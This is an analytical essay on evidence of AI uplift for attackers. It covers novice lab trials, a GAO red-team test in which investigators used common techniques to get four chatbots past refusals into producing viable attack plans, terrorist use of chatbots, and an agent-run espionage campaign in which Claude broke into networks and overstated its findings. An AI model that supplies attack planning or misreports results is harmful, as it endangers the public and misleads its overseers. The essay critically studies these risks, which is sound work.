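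The trial partly supports them. Without a teacher, 55% of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which is often given as an example of tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues describe this rate as much higher than anticipated, although they had assumed 53% when planning the trial. The Norwegian bomber also learned difficult practical work alone. But fewer than one in five participants completed the DNA task or the virus task, with or without AI. Jia and colleagues also cite the number of people who earn biology degrees or enter student competitions as evidence that the skills are easy to acquire, but most of those people have teachers and a laboratory that somebody else has set up.

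### What the notebooks showed

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which looks more closely at why people with AI failed the DNA task. Staff of both organisations had helped with the original trial. The paper starts from the trial's records, in which 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested any materials for the task requested the correct ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. Nearly four-fifths of the people with the right materials had apparently failed at the bench, which seemed to show that the obstacle was practical skill.

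The participants' notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used a combination that couldn't work, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, whose approach could have succeeded, 12 did succeed, a rate of 41% instead of 21%.

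Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' mistakes may partly explain why the trial found so little uplift. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether the other 31 people would have failed at the bench anyway. The 41% may also be too high an estimate for those 31, because the people who chose correctly may have been more careful in general.

If good advice had led all 60 to choose correctly, and they had succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 people with AI would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. If the 31 who chose wrongly had instead chosen correctly but succeeded at only half that rate, the total would have been about 18. Even the higher figure wouldn't have changed the main result much. If doubling success at the DNA task had also doubled the number who completed all three core tasks, the AI group would have had eight completions to the internet group's five, a difference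 that a trial of this size couldn't distinguish from chance.

Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 17 still failed, so practical difficulty also remained an obstacle. Attributing the wrong choices to the chatbots also requires a comparison with the internet group, in which 14 of 76 people completed the task. The chatbots made matters worse if people without AI chose wrongly less often, but if those people chose wrongly just as often, the chatbots failed to correct a mistake that novices make anyway.

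### Whether newer models would change the result

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial and handle poorly written questions much better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift. Torres told the magazine that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences.

Old transcripts can support part of this claim without new participants. A researcher can give a novice's original question to a new model and check the reply against the known answer. If the old reply was wrong and the new one is right, the advice has improved. But this test doesn't show what the novice would have done with the better advice. A better reply leads to a different next question, so the old transcript soon stops matching how the new conversation would go. The novice might also have ignored the advice,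 or followed it and then ruined the experiment through a mistake in the manual work.

Some evidence suggests that advice from newer models still fails on harder work. The magazine describes tests in which Anthropic asked people with doctorates to write protocols for complex virology experiments using its Opus and Mythos models. They worked much faster and wrote better protocols than people with only the internet, but every protocol contained critical errors that would have made it fail. One evaluator of a separate planning exercise said Mythos had proposed steps "which would actually guarantee failure". These results suggest that trained scientists, like novices, may have difficulty checking a model's advice. However, these were written exercises, and in a laboratory the scientists would at least have learned from a failed experiment that something was wrong.

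Only another laboratory trial can show whether better advice now helps more novices finish. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later in 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. It is hard to run trials fast enough to keep up with new models. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to Luca Righetti, who worked on it and wrote about it for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He proposes running a trial about every six months and testing several models together.

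Righetti thinks the first trial shows that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. But he warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in practice, because participants are still learning to use it and other developers may later build better tools around the same models. Participants in this trial had only four hours of training with chatbots. Torres says his team is particularly interested in people who already use them well.

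After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. A repeat of the same size couldn't confirm or refute a change that small. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the internet group's 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group, or tasks that more participants could finish.

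## A US government test of four chatbots in 2026

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for the US Congress, posed as ordinary users and tried to plan attacks using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, reports that all four chatbots produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. The investigators didn't try the same planning with only a search engine, so the test didn't measure how much the chatbots added to what is available on the web.

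### How the investigators ran the test

GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario involving an explosive device and mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. Every investigator had a chatbot, so the random assignment didn't make the test a controlled trial. The report omits the prompts and which chatbot gave which results.

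Both chatbots in the explosives scenario refused at first, and one of the two in the grid scenario refused to help obtain materials, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Both grid chatbots also removed some information after providing it. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that the auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors, and that one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. The investigators still got past the safeguards with common techniques and had usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours.

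The investigators checked this information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander looked at the instructions for a device and confirmed it would detonate. For safety, the investigators modified some of their checks and left some instructions untested. They judged the plans "largely viable", but said a real attack's success would also depend on circumstances beyond the information the chatbots supplied.

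The checks found that one proposed date didn't match the event it was meant to coincide with, some maps were inaccurate, and some answers overlooked physical barriers. Walsh told Cybernews that the explosives plans were "free of hallucinations" and that the problems were in the grid plans. The wrong date may not fit that account. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) describes an explosives test in which the chatbot picked a date because of scheduled public events. If that was the date the auditors found wrong, Walsh must have meant only that the technical instructions were sound.

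One failure is enough to show that safeguards can fail, so GAO didn't need a control group for that. Four failures in four tests are weaker evidence of how often safeguards fail. If each test had the same chance of getting past them, the result would be compatible with any chance above about 40%. The bomb squad commander's approval is weak evidence of uplift. The Justice Department found in 1997 that anyone interested could easily get detailed bomb-making instructions, so the commander might also have approved instructions copied from a library book.

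### Hours instead of weeks or months

In a passage quoted by CBS News, GAO calls the details the chatbots provided "not novel" and acknowledges that many of them are on the internet. The auditors were concerned that the chatbots had taken only hours to produce plans that "could have taken weeks or months", and that they could suggest ideas that basic research wouldn't readily turn up.

GAO's claim about ideas resembles Relman's account of a chatbot that answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. If GAO is right, the chatbots did more than speed up searching. But the comparison was with "basic research", and a skilled searcher might have found the same ideas. The public material understandably gives no example, so outsiders can't tell whether a chatbot raised an idea on its own or in response to an investigator's question.

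The claim about speed is easier to test, but GAO measured only how long planning took with AI. The report says that planning "could have" taken weeks or months without it. GAO's online summary omits that qualification and says that the platforms produced plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Neither the summary nor the press coverage explains where the estimate of weeks or months came from.

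The "hours" may count working time while the "weeks" count days on the calendar. Suppose that planning with a search engine takes 40 hours of work. Someone who spends two hours on it every evening would need nearly three weeks. An investigator who does the same job with a chatbot in 12 hours of testing has cut the work to about a third, but comparing "hours" with "weeks" makes the saving sound far larger.

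The 12 hours may also not include the time investigators spent learning to get past the safeguards and, afterwards, finding the errors in the answers. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A novice might take longer to get an answer and might never find the errors.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the investigation, as saying that a terrorist can leave an AI platform in under 12 hours with "a concrete playbook". Her claim goes further than the evidence supports, because the people who did this were federal investigators and they did not rely on the chatbots alone.

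### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic told GAO that the test couldn't measure uplift because it had no baseline that excluded the models. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any advantage in speed was outside the scope of its investigation, IBTimes UK reports. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that the tests were too few for statistical significance, captured a single point in time and couldn't support comparisons between platforms.

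Anthropic's objection is correct, although the company has an interest in playing down a finding about its own product. The objection is compatible with the argument by its chief executive, Amodei, that models already provide information beyond what Google could give. Amodei was writing mainly about biology, and Anthropic was asking for a comparison, not claiming that one would show no uplift. The company also told GAO that it didn't dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system by misrepresenting the purpose of a request.

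GAO's reply is partly reasonable, because Hassan had asked how people could misuse commercial AI tools, and an agency can answer that without studying search engines. But GAO also wrote that AI had reduced weeks or months to hours, which is a comparison it had declined to measure. It could have left the claim out or labelled it as the investigators' estimate.

GAO could have run a rough test of the claim with a small study. It could have given four similar investigators a search engine and 12 hours each, and randomly assigned who got a chatbot. If all four without chatbots had failed and all four with them had succeeded, a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. That would meet the conventional standard for significance, though not the stricter one of 0.5%. If even one of the investigators without AI had succeeded, the figure would have been about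 14%, so a test this small could detect only an enormous advantage, which is what GAO was claiming.

### Who supplied the details

OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. According to MeriTalk, the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred OpenAI to its description of the method and said that ChatGPT had in the end provided information that could be used in an attack.

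That shows whether ChatGPT provided anything harmful, but not how much of the plan depended on it. An investigator who knows what a workable plan must contain can steer a conversation towards it with well-chosen questions, whereas a novice wouldn't know what to ask. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot how to test a particular boiler valve has already done most of the diagnosis, while someone who asks why the boiler is cold has supplied very little, though both may end up with the same instructions.

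OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and, according to FedScoop, identified three that fell short of its policies. Walsh says that one company, which he doesn't name, classified the responses to more than 300 prompts as about a third harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. He adds that the investigators still got what they wanted.

One explanation is that a few bad answers supplied the parts that the investigators couldn't have found easily. If so, a safeguard that works 99% of the time can still fail on the requests that matter most. Another is that most of the plan came from acceptable answers to ordinary questions about places and schedules, which a search engine could also have answered. OpenAI's count of three failures also reflects its own view of what its policies forbid, and GAO might count more. A reviewer with access to the full conversations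 could settle much of this by marking where each part of a plan first appeared. GAO could publish the totals without the contents.

Anthropic's objection is more basic than the other company's. Even if ChatGPT had supplied every word of a plan, the investigators might have put together an equally good one from the web.

### Newer models and the library comparison

The companies also replied that their products had improved. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. An OpenAI spokesperson says the same about ChatGPT in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026), and points to safety improvements in the GPT-6 family. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said it had strengthened its moderation. It also said the paid, US-based accounts GAO had used carry less risk than free or foreign ones. This is limited reassurance, because a would-be attacker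 in the United States can also pay for an account.

OpenAI supported its claim by giving the old requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives. Astra refused the requests that had led to all three responses OpenAI judged unacceptable. Nobody outside the company verified the result for the report. Replaying old requests can't show what users would have done next, as with the transcripts from the laboratory trial. The investigators had continued after refusals in the original test.

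Stronger safeguards would make harmful help harder to get but would not change how useful it is to someone who gets it. Google addressed usefulness more directly after a March 2026 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation. The company said its current model had given nothing actionable beyond what a person could find in a library or on the open web.

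GAO could accept Google's point and still worry. It also says that much of the information was already public, and its main concern was how quickly a person could turn that information into a plan, while Google's reply is about what the answers contained. The reply is also Google's judgement of its own product, and it depends on what counts as "actionable". A list of shops is public, for example, but picking the relevant ones and putting them in order may be the help a novice needs.

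Independent researchers could check Google's claim by giving skilled searchers the goal of each conversation, but not the chatbot's answers, and seeing how much of the same material they find. This test wouldn't show whether a chatbot makes the material easier for novices to use.

### A trial that would answer the objections

Researchers could answer both Anthropic and OpenAI with one experiment. They could randomly split teams of novices into two equal groups, giving one a search engine without AI features and the other the same search engine plus a chatbot. All the teams would get the same instructions and amount of time. A third group could use the chatbot with its safeguards switched off, which would show how much of any advantage the safeguards normally remove.

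The task could be harmless but similar in structure, such as planning an emergency delivery of medical equipment in an unfamiliar city. Teams would have to choose a site, a route, suppliers and a time. A harmless task is easier to publish and repeat, but it wouldn't trigger refusals or test dangerous technical knowledge. To test those, researchers would need a restricted study that keeps its plans secret, as GAO's did.

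Experts would score the plans without knowing which teams had used AI. Chatbots have a recognisable style, so someone would first have to rewrite every plan in the same format. The experts should record critical errors separately from overall quality, as in Anthropic's trials. They should also score a few plans by experienced professionals, to show what a good score looks like. Logs of searches and conversations would let other reviewers trace each part of a plan to the team, the chatbot or a website.

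Speed needs a separate measure, and a 12-hour limit would be too short. The invented results below show the share of teams with a viable plan after 12 and 80 hours of work.

| What AI does | Search only, 12 hours | Search only, 80 hours | With AI, 12 hours | With AI, 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly saves time | 10% | 75% | 70% | 80% |
| Gets people past a stage where most would fail | 10% | 15% | 70% | 80% |

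After 12 hours the two cases look identical. In the first, most of the search-only teams have caught up by 80 hours, as GAO's comparison of hours with weeks implies. In the second, they never catch up, which is closer to Amodei's argument. Saving time could still matter a great deal for people who would otherwise lose patience, but paid trial participants have a reason to keep going that a lone attacker lacks.

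Researchers should report how many teams had finished by each point, not just the average time of those that finished. If only a few search-only teams succeed, they may be unusually quick, so their average time could be shorter than the AI teams' even though most search-only teams failed.

With 20 teams in each group, the trial could distinguish between these two cases, but it couldn't show that AI makes no difference to eventual success. If 15 of the search-only teams and 16 of the AI teams finished within 80 hours, the true effect of AI on the success rate could still be anywhere from a drop of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 30. Reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 40% would take 80 to 90 teams in each group. That is a large study, but participants would need only desks and computers, and Gupta and colleagues have already run a planning trial with 527 people.

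## Violent plots in which chatbots were used

GAO's investigators went no further than a plan, but police and researchers have begun to document real plotters who used chatbots. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (October 2026), an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. These cases are good evidence that plotters use chatbots, but weak evidence that chatbots helped them more than a search engine would have, because nobody knows how the same people would have done with one.

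### Counting the plots

Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, who wrote the ICCT analysis, examined whether chatbots help people prepare attacks. They set aside propaganda, which many militants already make with AI. In their introduction, they mention "at least eleven" plots and then say they analysed twelve, without explaining the difference. They describe the eleven as terrorist or extremist plots from a stated period and two continents, and the twelve only as "violent plots" that chatbots supported. The twelfth may be an older case or one without a clear ideology, or it may fit the first description, since "at least eleven" allows for more.

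Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager used AI in the "potential planning" and have disclosed few other details. We can't tell from an allegation like this what the teenager used the AI for or whether it helped.

ICCT writes that AI is quickly becoming a key feature of terrorist activities. Eleven plots in 22 months is one every two months, and whether that is a lot depends on how many plots there were in total. The count would rise as chatbot use spread, even if AI made no difference to the plots. Suppose a region has 100 plots a year, and plotters take up chatbots at the same rate as everyone else until half of them use one. The number of plots involving AI would rise from zero to 50 a year, with no increase in the total number of plots or in any plot's chance of success.

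Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, has a higher count. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that the organisation identified 30 cases of AI assisting terrorist plots, with a combined death toll of more than 70. Its cases extend beyond Europe and North America, which may explain much of the difference. The death toll covers everyone who died in attacks where AI played some part, including people who would have died anyway.

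### Las Vegas, January 2025

On 1 January 2025 a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International hotel in Las Vegas. Its driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, had fatally shot himself. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that, according to police, he asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks, and how to buy a phone without identifying himself. He also asked about the law in Arizona, according to MPR News (2025).

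A search engine could have answered most of these questions. OpenAI told Scripps News that ChatGPT had responded with "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but its account is plausible for the questions about shops and state law. A useful answer to the question about quantity, however, depends on what the person wants to do. If ChatGPT worked out a figure for his plan, it did some of the adapting that a search engine would have left to him. The list of questions doesn't show whether ChatGPT did this, or whether he relied on the answer.

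The questions also resemble ordinary searches more than guided assistance, because police described a set of things to look up rather than a problem he kept coming back to.

ChatGPT's help probably didn't change the outcome. Livelsberger was a soldier with years of training, and few of his questions concerned anything obscure. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reports that he asked them the day before he rented the truck. He might have needed an afternoon to find the same answers with a search engine, so ChatGPT most likely saved him a few hours. It could have mattered more if he was wavering and a slower search would have put him off, but there is no way to tell that from his questions.

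Kevin McMahill, the sheriff in Las Vegas, called the use of AI a "game-changer". He said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT was necessary. The Las Vegas Review-Journal consulted experts, who disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role should raise concerns.

### Delhi, Tumbler Ridge and Windsor

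In November 2025, a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least a dozen people. Tech Against Terrorism links the plot to an Al-Qaeda-aligned cell whose "in-house engineer" had researched the device using ChatGPT and YouTube. It calls the attack an early, lethal example of AI as an "operational assistant".

The mention of YouTube makes that description hard to assess. A video is passive access, and participants in Active Site's laboratory trial called YouTube helpful more often than any single chatbot. The engineer might have learned the essentials from videos and used ChatGPT to clear up details, or he might have failed without ChatGPT. Other members of his cell may also have known things that neither source taught him. The National doesn't report which information came from which source. If videos would have been enough, the dozen deaths would still belong in the count of more than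 70, but they would not be evidence of uplift.

Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned an account linked to her eight months earlier, according to TAG24's *Happy (and safe) shooting!*. The company was concerned about use linked to violent activity but didn't tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The family of an injured girl is suing OpenAI over that decision.

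It is unclear from OpenAI's explanation whether ChatGPT gave her any practical help. Any help from that account ended eight months before the attack, although a banned user can open another account or switch to another chatbot. The clearest connection between the AI and the attack is a missed opportunity to prevent it, which a library book could not have given anyone. Conversations with a chatbot can expose a plotter as well as help one, but somebody has to act on what the conversations show.

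Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, and he was later convicted of treason. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, recounts that he had discussed his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. A search engine could not have given him that companionship, but the companionship bears on his motive rather than his ability, and the article warns that technology rarely turns anyone into a terrorist by itself. A list of plots "involving AI" can therefore mix shopping questions, technical research and a simulated relationship.

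### Boko Haram's AI units

The best evidence that militants have received continuing help from chatbots comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group whose insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people. They included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. She held 57 face-to-face interviews, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, she dates them to the summer of 2025 and early 2026. Repeated interviews let her check the details of earlier accounts, but the sample is small.

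They told her that Boko Haram had used AI since 2023. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reports that foreign fighters from Islamic State brought laptops and paid subscriptions and trained selected commanders. Both of the group's factions then set up AI units. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* says that fighters sent questions to these units, which asked the chatbots and passed back the advice. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the group used AI before, during and after missions. This is the kind of guided assistance Amodei worries about.

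One attack failed because the fighters' motorcycles couldn't cross the trenches that soldiers had dug around their bases. In Pulse Nigeria's *Boko Haram now prompts AI?*, a former commander says that the fighters had seen motorcycles jump in a film and asked AI how to do it. They told it which motorcycles they had and how far they needed to jump, and it "gave us steps on what we have to do". Mechanics modified the motorcycles, and the riders practised before launching another attack.

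The fighters got the idea from a film, and mechanics and riders did the physical work. If the commander's account is right, the chatbot adapted general knowledge to their motorcycles and the distance they had to jump. A search engine might have found advice from stunt riders, but the fighters would have had to adapt it themselves. Another former commander told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you," and said that AI gives accuracy. But the riders still had to practise the jump repeatedly, so the chatbot's advice didn't eliminate trial and error.

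Other stories are harder to interpret. A former member told Juelich that the group used to send 200 fighters on a raid and had once lost 60 of them, but had learned from AI that it sometimes makes sense to send 20. A raid by 20 people can lose at most 20, so fewer deaths per raid wouldn't show that the advice was good. To tell whether the raids improved, we would need to know how often small and large ones succeeded against similar targets. Many military manuals also cover small-unit tactics, and the foreign trainers could presumably have taught them without a chatbot.

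The trainers arrived at about the same time as the AI, so an improvement after 2023 could be due to either, or to another year of fighting. Former members may sincerely credit the chatbot because it was the most striking new thing. They might also exaggerate how advanced the group was, or remember the answers that worked and forget the rest. One of them said that there was nothing they hadn't received an answer on, which suggests the chatbot was willing to answer but doesn't show that the answers were right.

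Premium Times read the 93-page report and found no forensic evidence or platform records to confirm the interviews. Juelich acknowledges that she couldn't corroborate several claims. She also cautions that her study can't determine whether AI measurably improved the group's capabilities, only that former members thought it did. Some later summaries omit this caution. ICCT says her research demonstrates how easily terrorist groups can bypass "all guardrails", but ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users had got round "some safeguards".

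The interviews do describe behavior that counts of plots can't show, such as returning to a chatbot over months or years, comparing answers from several systems and asking what went wrong after a failure. Juelich told AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that terrorist groups had adopted AI much faster and more systematically than researchers had thought. Her evidence supports that conclusion about use fairly well, since people would be unlikely to invent many of the details.

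### Who gets caught

Investigators learn most about the plots they stop, because they can search a surviving suspect's devices and the suspect faces trial. *AI and Bomb Plots* (March 2026), a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains why this matters for measuring uplift. It finds that law enforcement foils a large fraction of bomb plots. It argues that future AI could make plotters more skilled but also harder to detect, either by advising them on secrecy or by giving them help they would otherwise seek from other people.

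Some plotters already get help online from experienced terrorists, who answer questions and tailor their guidance much as a chatbot might. Replacing such a mentor with a chatbot might add little to a plotter's skill but remove the contact that would have led police to the plot. The Ohio cell that Kenney described was looking for a trainer when it found a man working undercover for the FBI.

The invented figures below show how such a change could go unnoticed if AI helped plotters avoid detection but did nothing else for them.

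| Plotters | Plots | Foiled | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| With AI | 100 | 60 | 40 |

AI has doubled the number of attacks, but a researcher who studied only foiled plots would miss the 20 additional attackers, whom AI helped most. Fewer than half of the plots in that sample would involve AI, and the files of the 60 people who were caught would make the chatbot seem to have helped them little.

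The bias can also go in the other direction. Police investigate a completed attack more thoroughly than a plot they stopped early, so they may be more likely to find out that the attacker used a chatbot. Abandoned plots rarely come to anyone's attention, and some may have ended because a chatbot refused to help or gave bad advice.

### What the attackers leave behind

When other traces of a plot have disappeared, chat logs make AI look more important than it was. A chatbot conversation may survive on the company's servers, with every question in order, even after the user has wiped their computer. Reading a book leaves no such record, and a person can browse in private or delete their history. Suppose a plotter spends 40 hours reading websites and one hour with a chatbot. If only the conversation survives, the plot will seem to investigators to have been planned with AI. Police are also more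 likely to mention a chatbot than a search engine at a news conference, because using a search engine is no longer newsworthy.

A model that runs on the user's own computer leaves less evidence than a search engine would, because it sends nothing to a company. Plotters who use such models could be missing from every count of plots involving chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism tested two of these models whose safeguards had been removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of its dangerous requests.

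A complete chat log could show that a plotter got stuck, asked for help and then got past the difficulty, which would be much better evidence than a list of topics. But it couldn't show whether a forum or a video would have solved the problem the next day, and researchers can't run a controlled trial on would-be attackers to find out. A large set of cases could reduce the uncertainty if it included plots without AI and recorded what each person already knew, which other sources they used and whether their devices worked.

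Most specialists who have looked at the evidence think AI's effect has been modest so far. The GovAI report describes AI's contribution to the misuse of explosives as unclear but probably limited, according to the Bulgarian news article *ИИ учи терористи как да бъдат по-добри* (2026). The West Point article finds that case studies show gains in efficiency rather than new capabilities, and Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that AI is mostly a "force multiplier" for groups that already have some capability. A modest effect could still mean many more deaths, because a group that attacks every week gains more from a small improvement than a lone plotter who will attack once.

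Jonathan Hall, the British reviewer of terrorism legislation, thought in 2025 that any gains from chatbots were likely to matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups, and might be "incremental rather than dramatic", according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*. A chatbot gives a lone attacker more of what he lacks, because he has nobody else to ask. But Boko Haram could afford subscriptions, train people to use them and survive failures that would have ended a lone attacker's plans. The cases can't show who gains more, because the evidence from Las Vegas is a list of questions put to a chatbot, while the evidence from Nigeria is people's recollections.

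The companies could supply some of the missing evidence. Boko Haram's members say they used accounts opened in other countries, and the companies may still have the conversations. Those records could help check the fighters' claims in interviews that they returned to the chatbots with problems and got better answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all responded to Juelich's findings, but none said whether it had found the accounts.

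## AI agents that obtain materials and carry out steps

The plotters and fighters in these cases got advice from chatbots and did everything else themselves, including rebuilding the motorcycles. An AI agent can carry out some steps itself. Kevin Walsh of GAO told Cybernews that a chatbot can plan your holiday, while an agent could one day book it. He added that AI can't go down to the store for you, but that in cybersecurity agents are "doing the thing". Agents can do most of the work of breaking into a computer network because it requires no physical materials. In biology, they still depend on people and companies for almost everything physical.

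### What a search engine leaves undone

A search for flights produces a list of pages, some of which sell tickets, but the traveller still has to pick one, type in a passport number and pay. An AI agent can carry out these steps and complete the booking.

When an AI agent carries out the steps itself, what is already public matters less. A complete account of how to break into a particular network could sit on the web for years without anyone breaking in. It is fairer to compare an agent with other things that could do the work, such as a program written for the job or a person hired to do it. Both existed long before AI, but a program handles only the situations its author foresaw, and a hired person must be paid and may ask awkward questions. An agent can handle more situations than the program and usually costs less than the person.

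An agent also acts on its own answers, without a user deciding whether to follow them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with language models usually scored lower than the best model alone, probably because they couldn't tell when to trust it. An agent avoids that loss, but it also acts without a person who might notice a mistake, such as a flight booked to Sydney, Nova Scotia, instead of Sydney, Australia.

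A chatbot that describes a holiday deals only with its user, but an agent that books one also has to deal with an airline, a hotel and a bank, any of which can ask for identification, decline the business or report something odd. How much an agent adds to someone's ability to do harm therefore depends on who or what receives its requests. Requests for biological materials usually go to a company that can check the order, whereas those in a computer intrusion often go to a machine that will admit anyone with a working password.

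### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of agents doing harmful work. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

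A human operator entered a target, and several copies of Claude surveyed its systems and looked for weaknesses. Once a person approved, the copies broke in, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the data they found by its value to an intelligence service. People also decided whether to use stolen passwords to get further into the systems and what data to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. These figures depend on whether one counts time or decisions. In one of the company's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next move. The person's share of the time was between 1% and 14%, but their share of the decisions was much larger because the break-in couldn't start without their approval.

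The figures also seem to leave out the preparation. People built the framework that ran the operation and connected Claude to hacking tools. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, and he described the result as an operator who could "scale themselves fairly dramatically" rather than as full automation.

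That is a large saving if he is right. But a state intelligence service is unlikely to be short of hackers, so the saving may have mattered less to this group than to most others.

Claude also overstated what it had found. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its claims. Testing a password usually takes less than a second. Novices in Active Site's laboratory trial had a similar problem with bad advice, but they might learn only after days of work that they had used the wrong DNA.

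### What outsiders doubted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques in the report were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that would let others look for the same attackers. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared the traces privately with technology firms and research laboratories. A column in SC Media pointed out that disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from the victims, coordination with government agencies and analysis by independent researchers. Anthropic says that it coordinated with the authorities. The column appeared less than a day after the report, too early to know whether outside corroboration would follow.

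Anthropic's main evidence that Claude was acting, and not just advising, is speed. At its peak the operation sent several requests per second, too fast for anyone to read the replies, and far more data went into the model than text came out. But an ordinary script can send requests just as fast, so speed is good evidence of automation and weaker evidence of judgement. Logs showing that Claude chose a next step nobody had programmed would be more convincing. Anthropic describes such choices, for example working out which stolen passwords opened which systems, but the public has only its description.

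Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which "could have been done with standard tooling". Anthropic later made the same complaint about GAO's test of chatbots.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a Chinese state group would choose an American company's model, since the company could watch what the group did. She suspected that the group wanted the publicity. If so, the group's campaign is a poor guide to how attackers who want to stay hidden would use agents.

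Two other results suggest that AI can do this sort of work, which makes Anthropic's account of what happened in September 2025 more plausible but does not confirm it. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University built a similar framework around ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. A tool from the start-up XBOW reached the top of the rankings on sites where people compete to find security flaws.

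### Ready-made hacking tools

Anthropic says that GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers, and that the group's own code mainly connected them. Tools like these did work for unskilled people long before AI. For example, someone can run a password cracker without understanding cryptography. Computer worms, which break into machines and copy themselves to others without human direction, date from the 1980s.

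This is a better precedent for agents than the web is, and it counts against the claim that AI was the first technology to carry out harmful steps for people who couldn't do them by hand.

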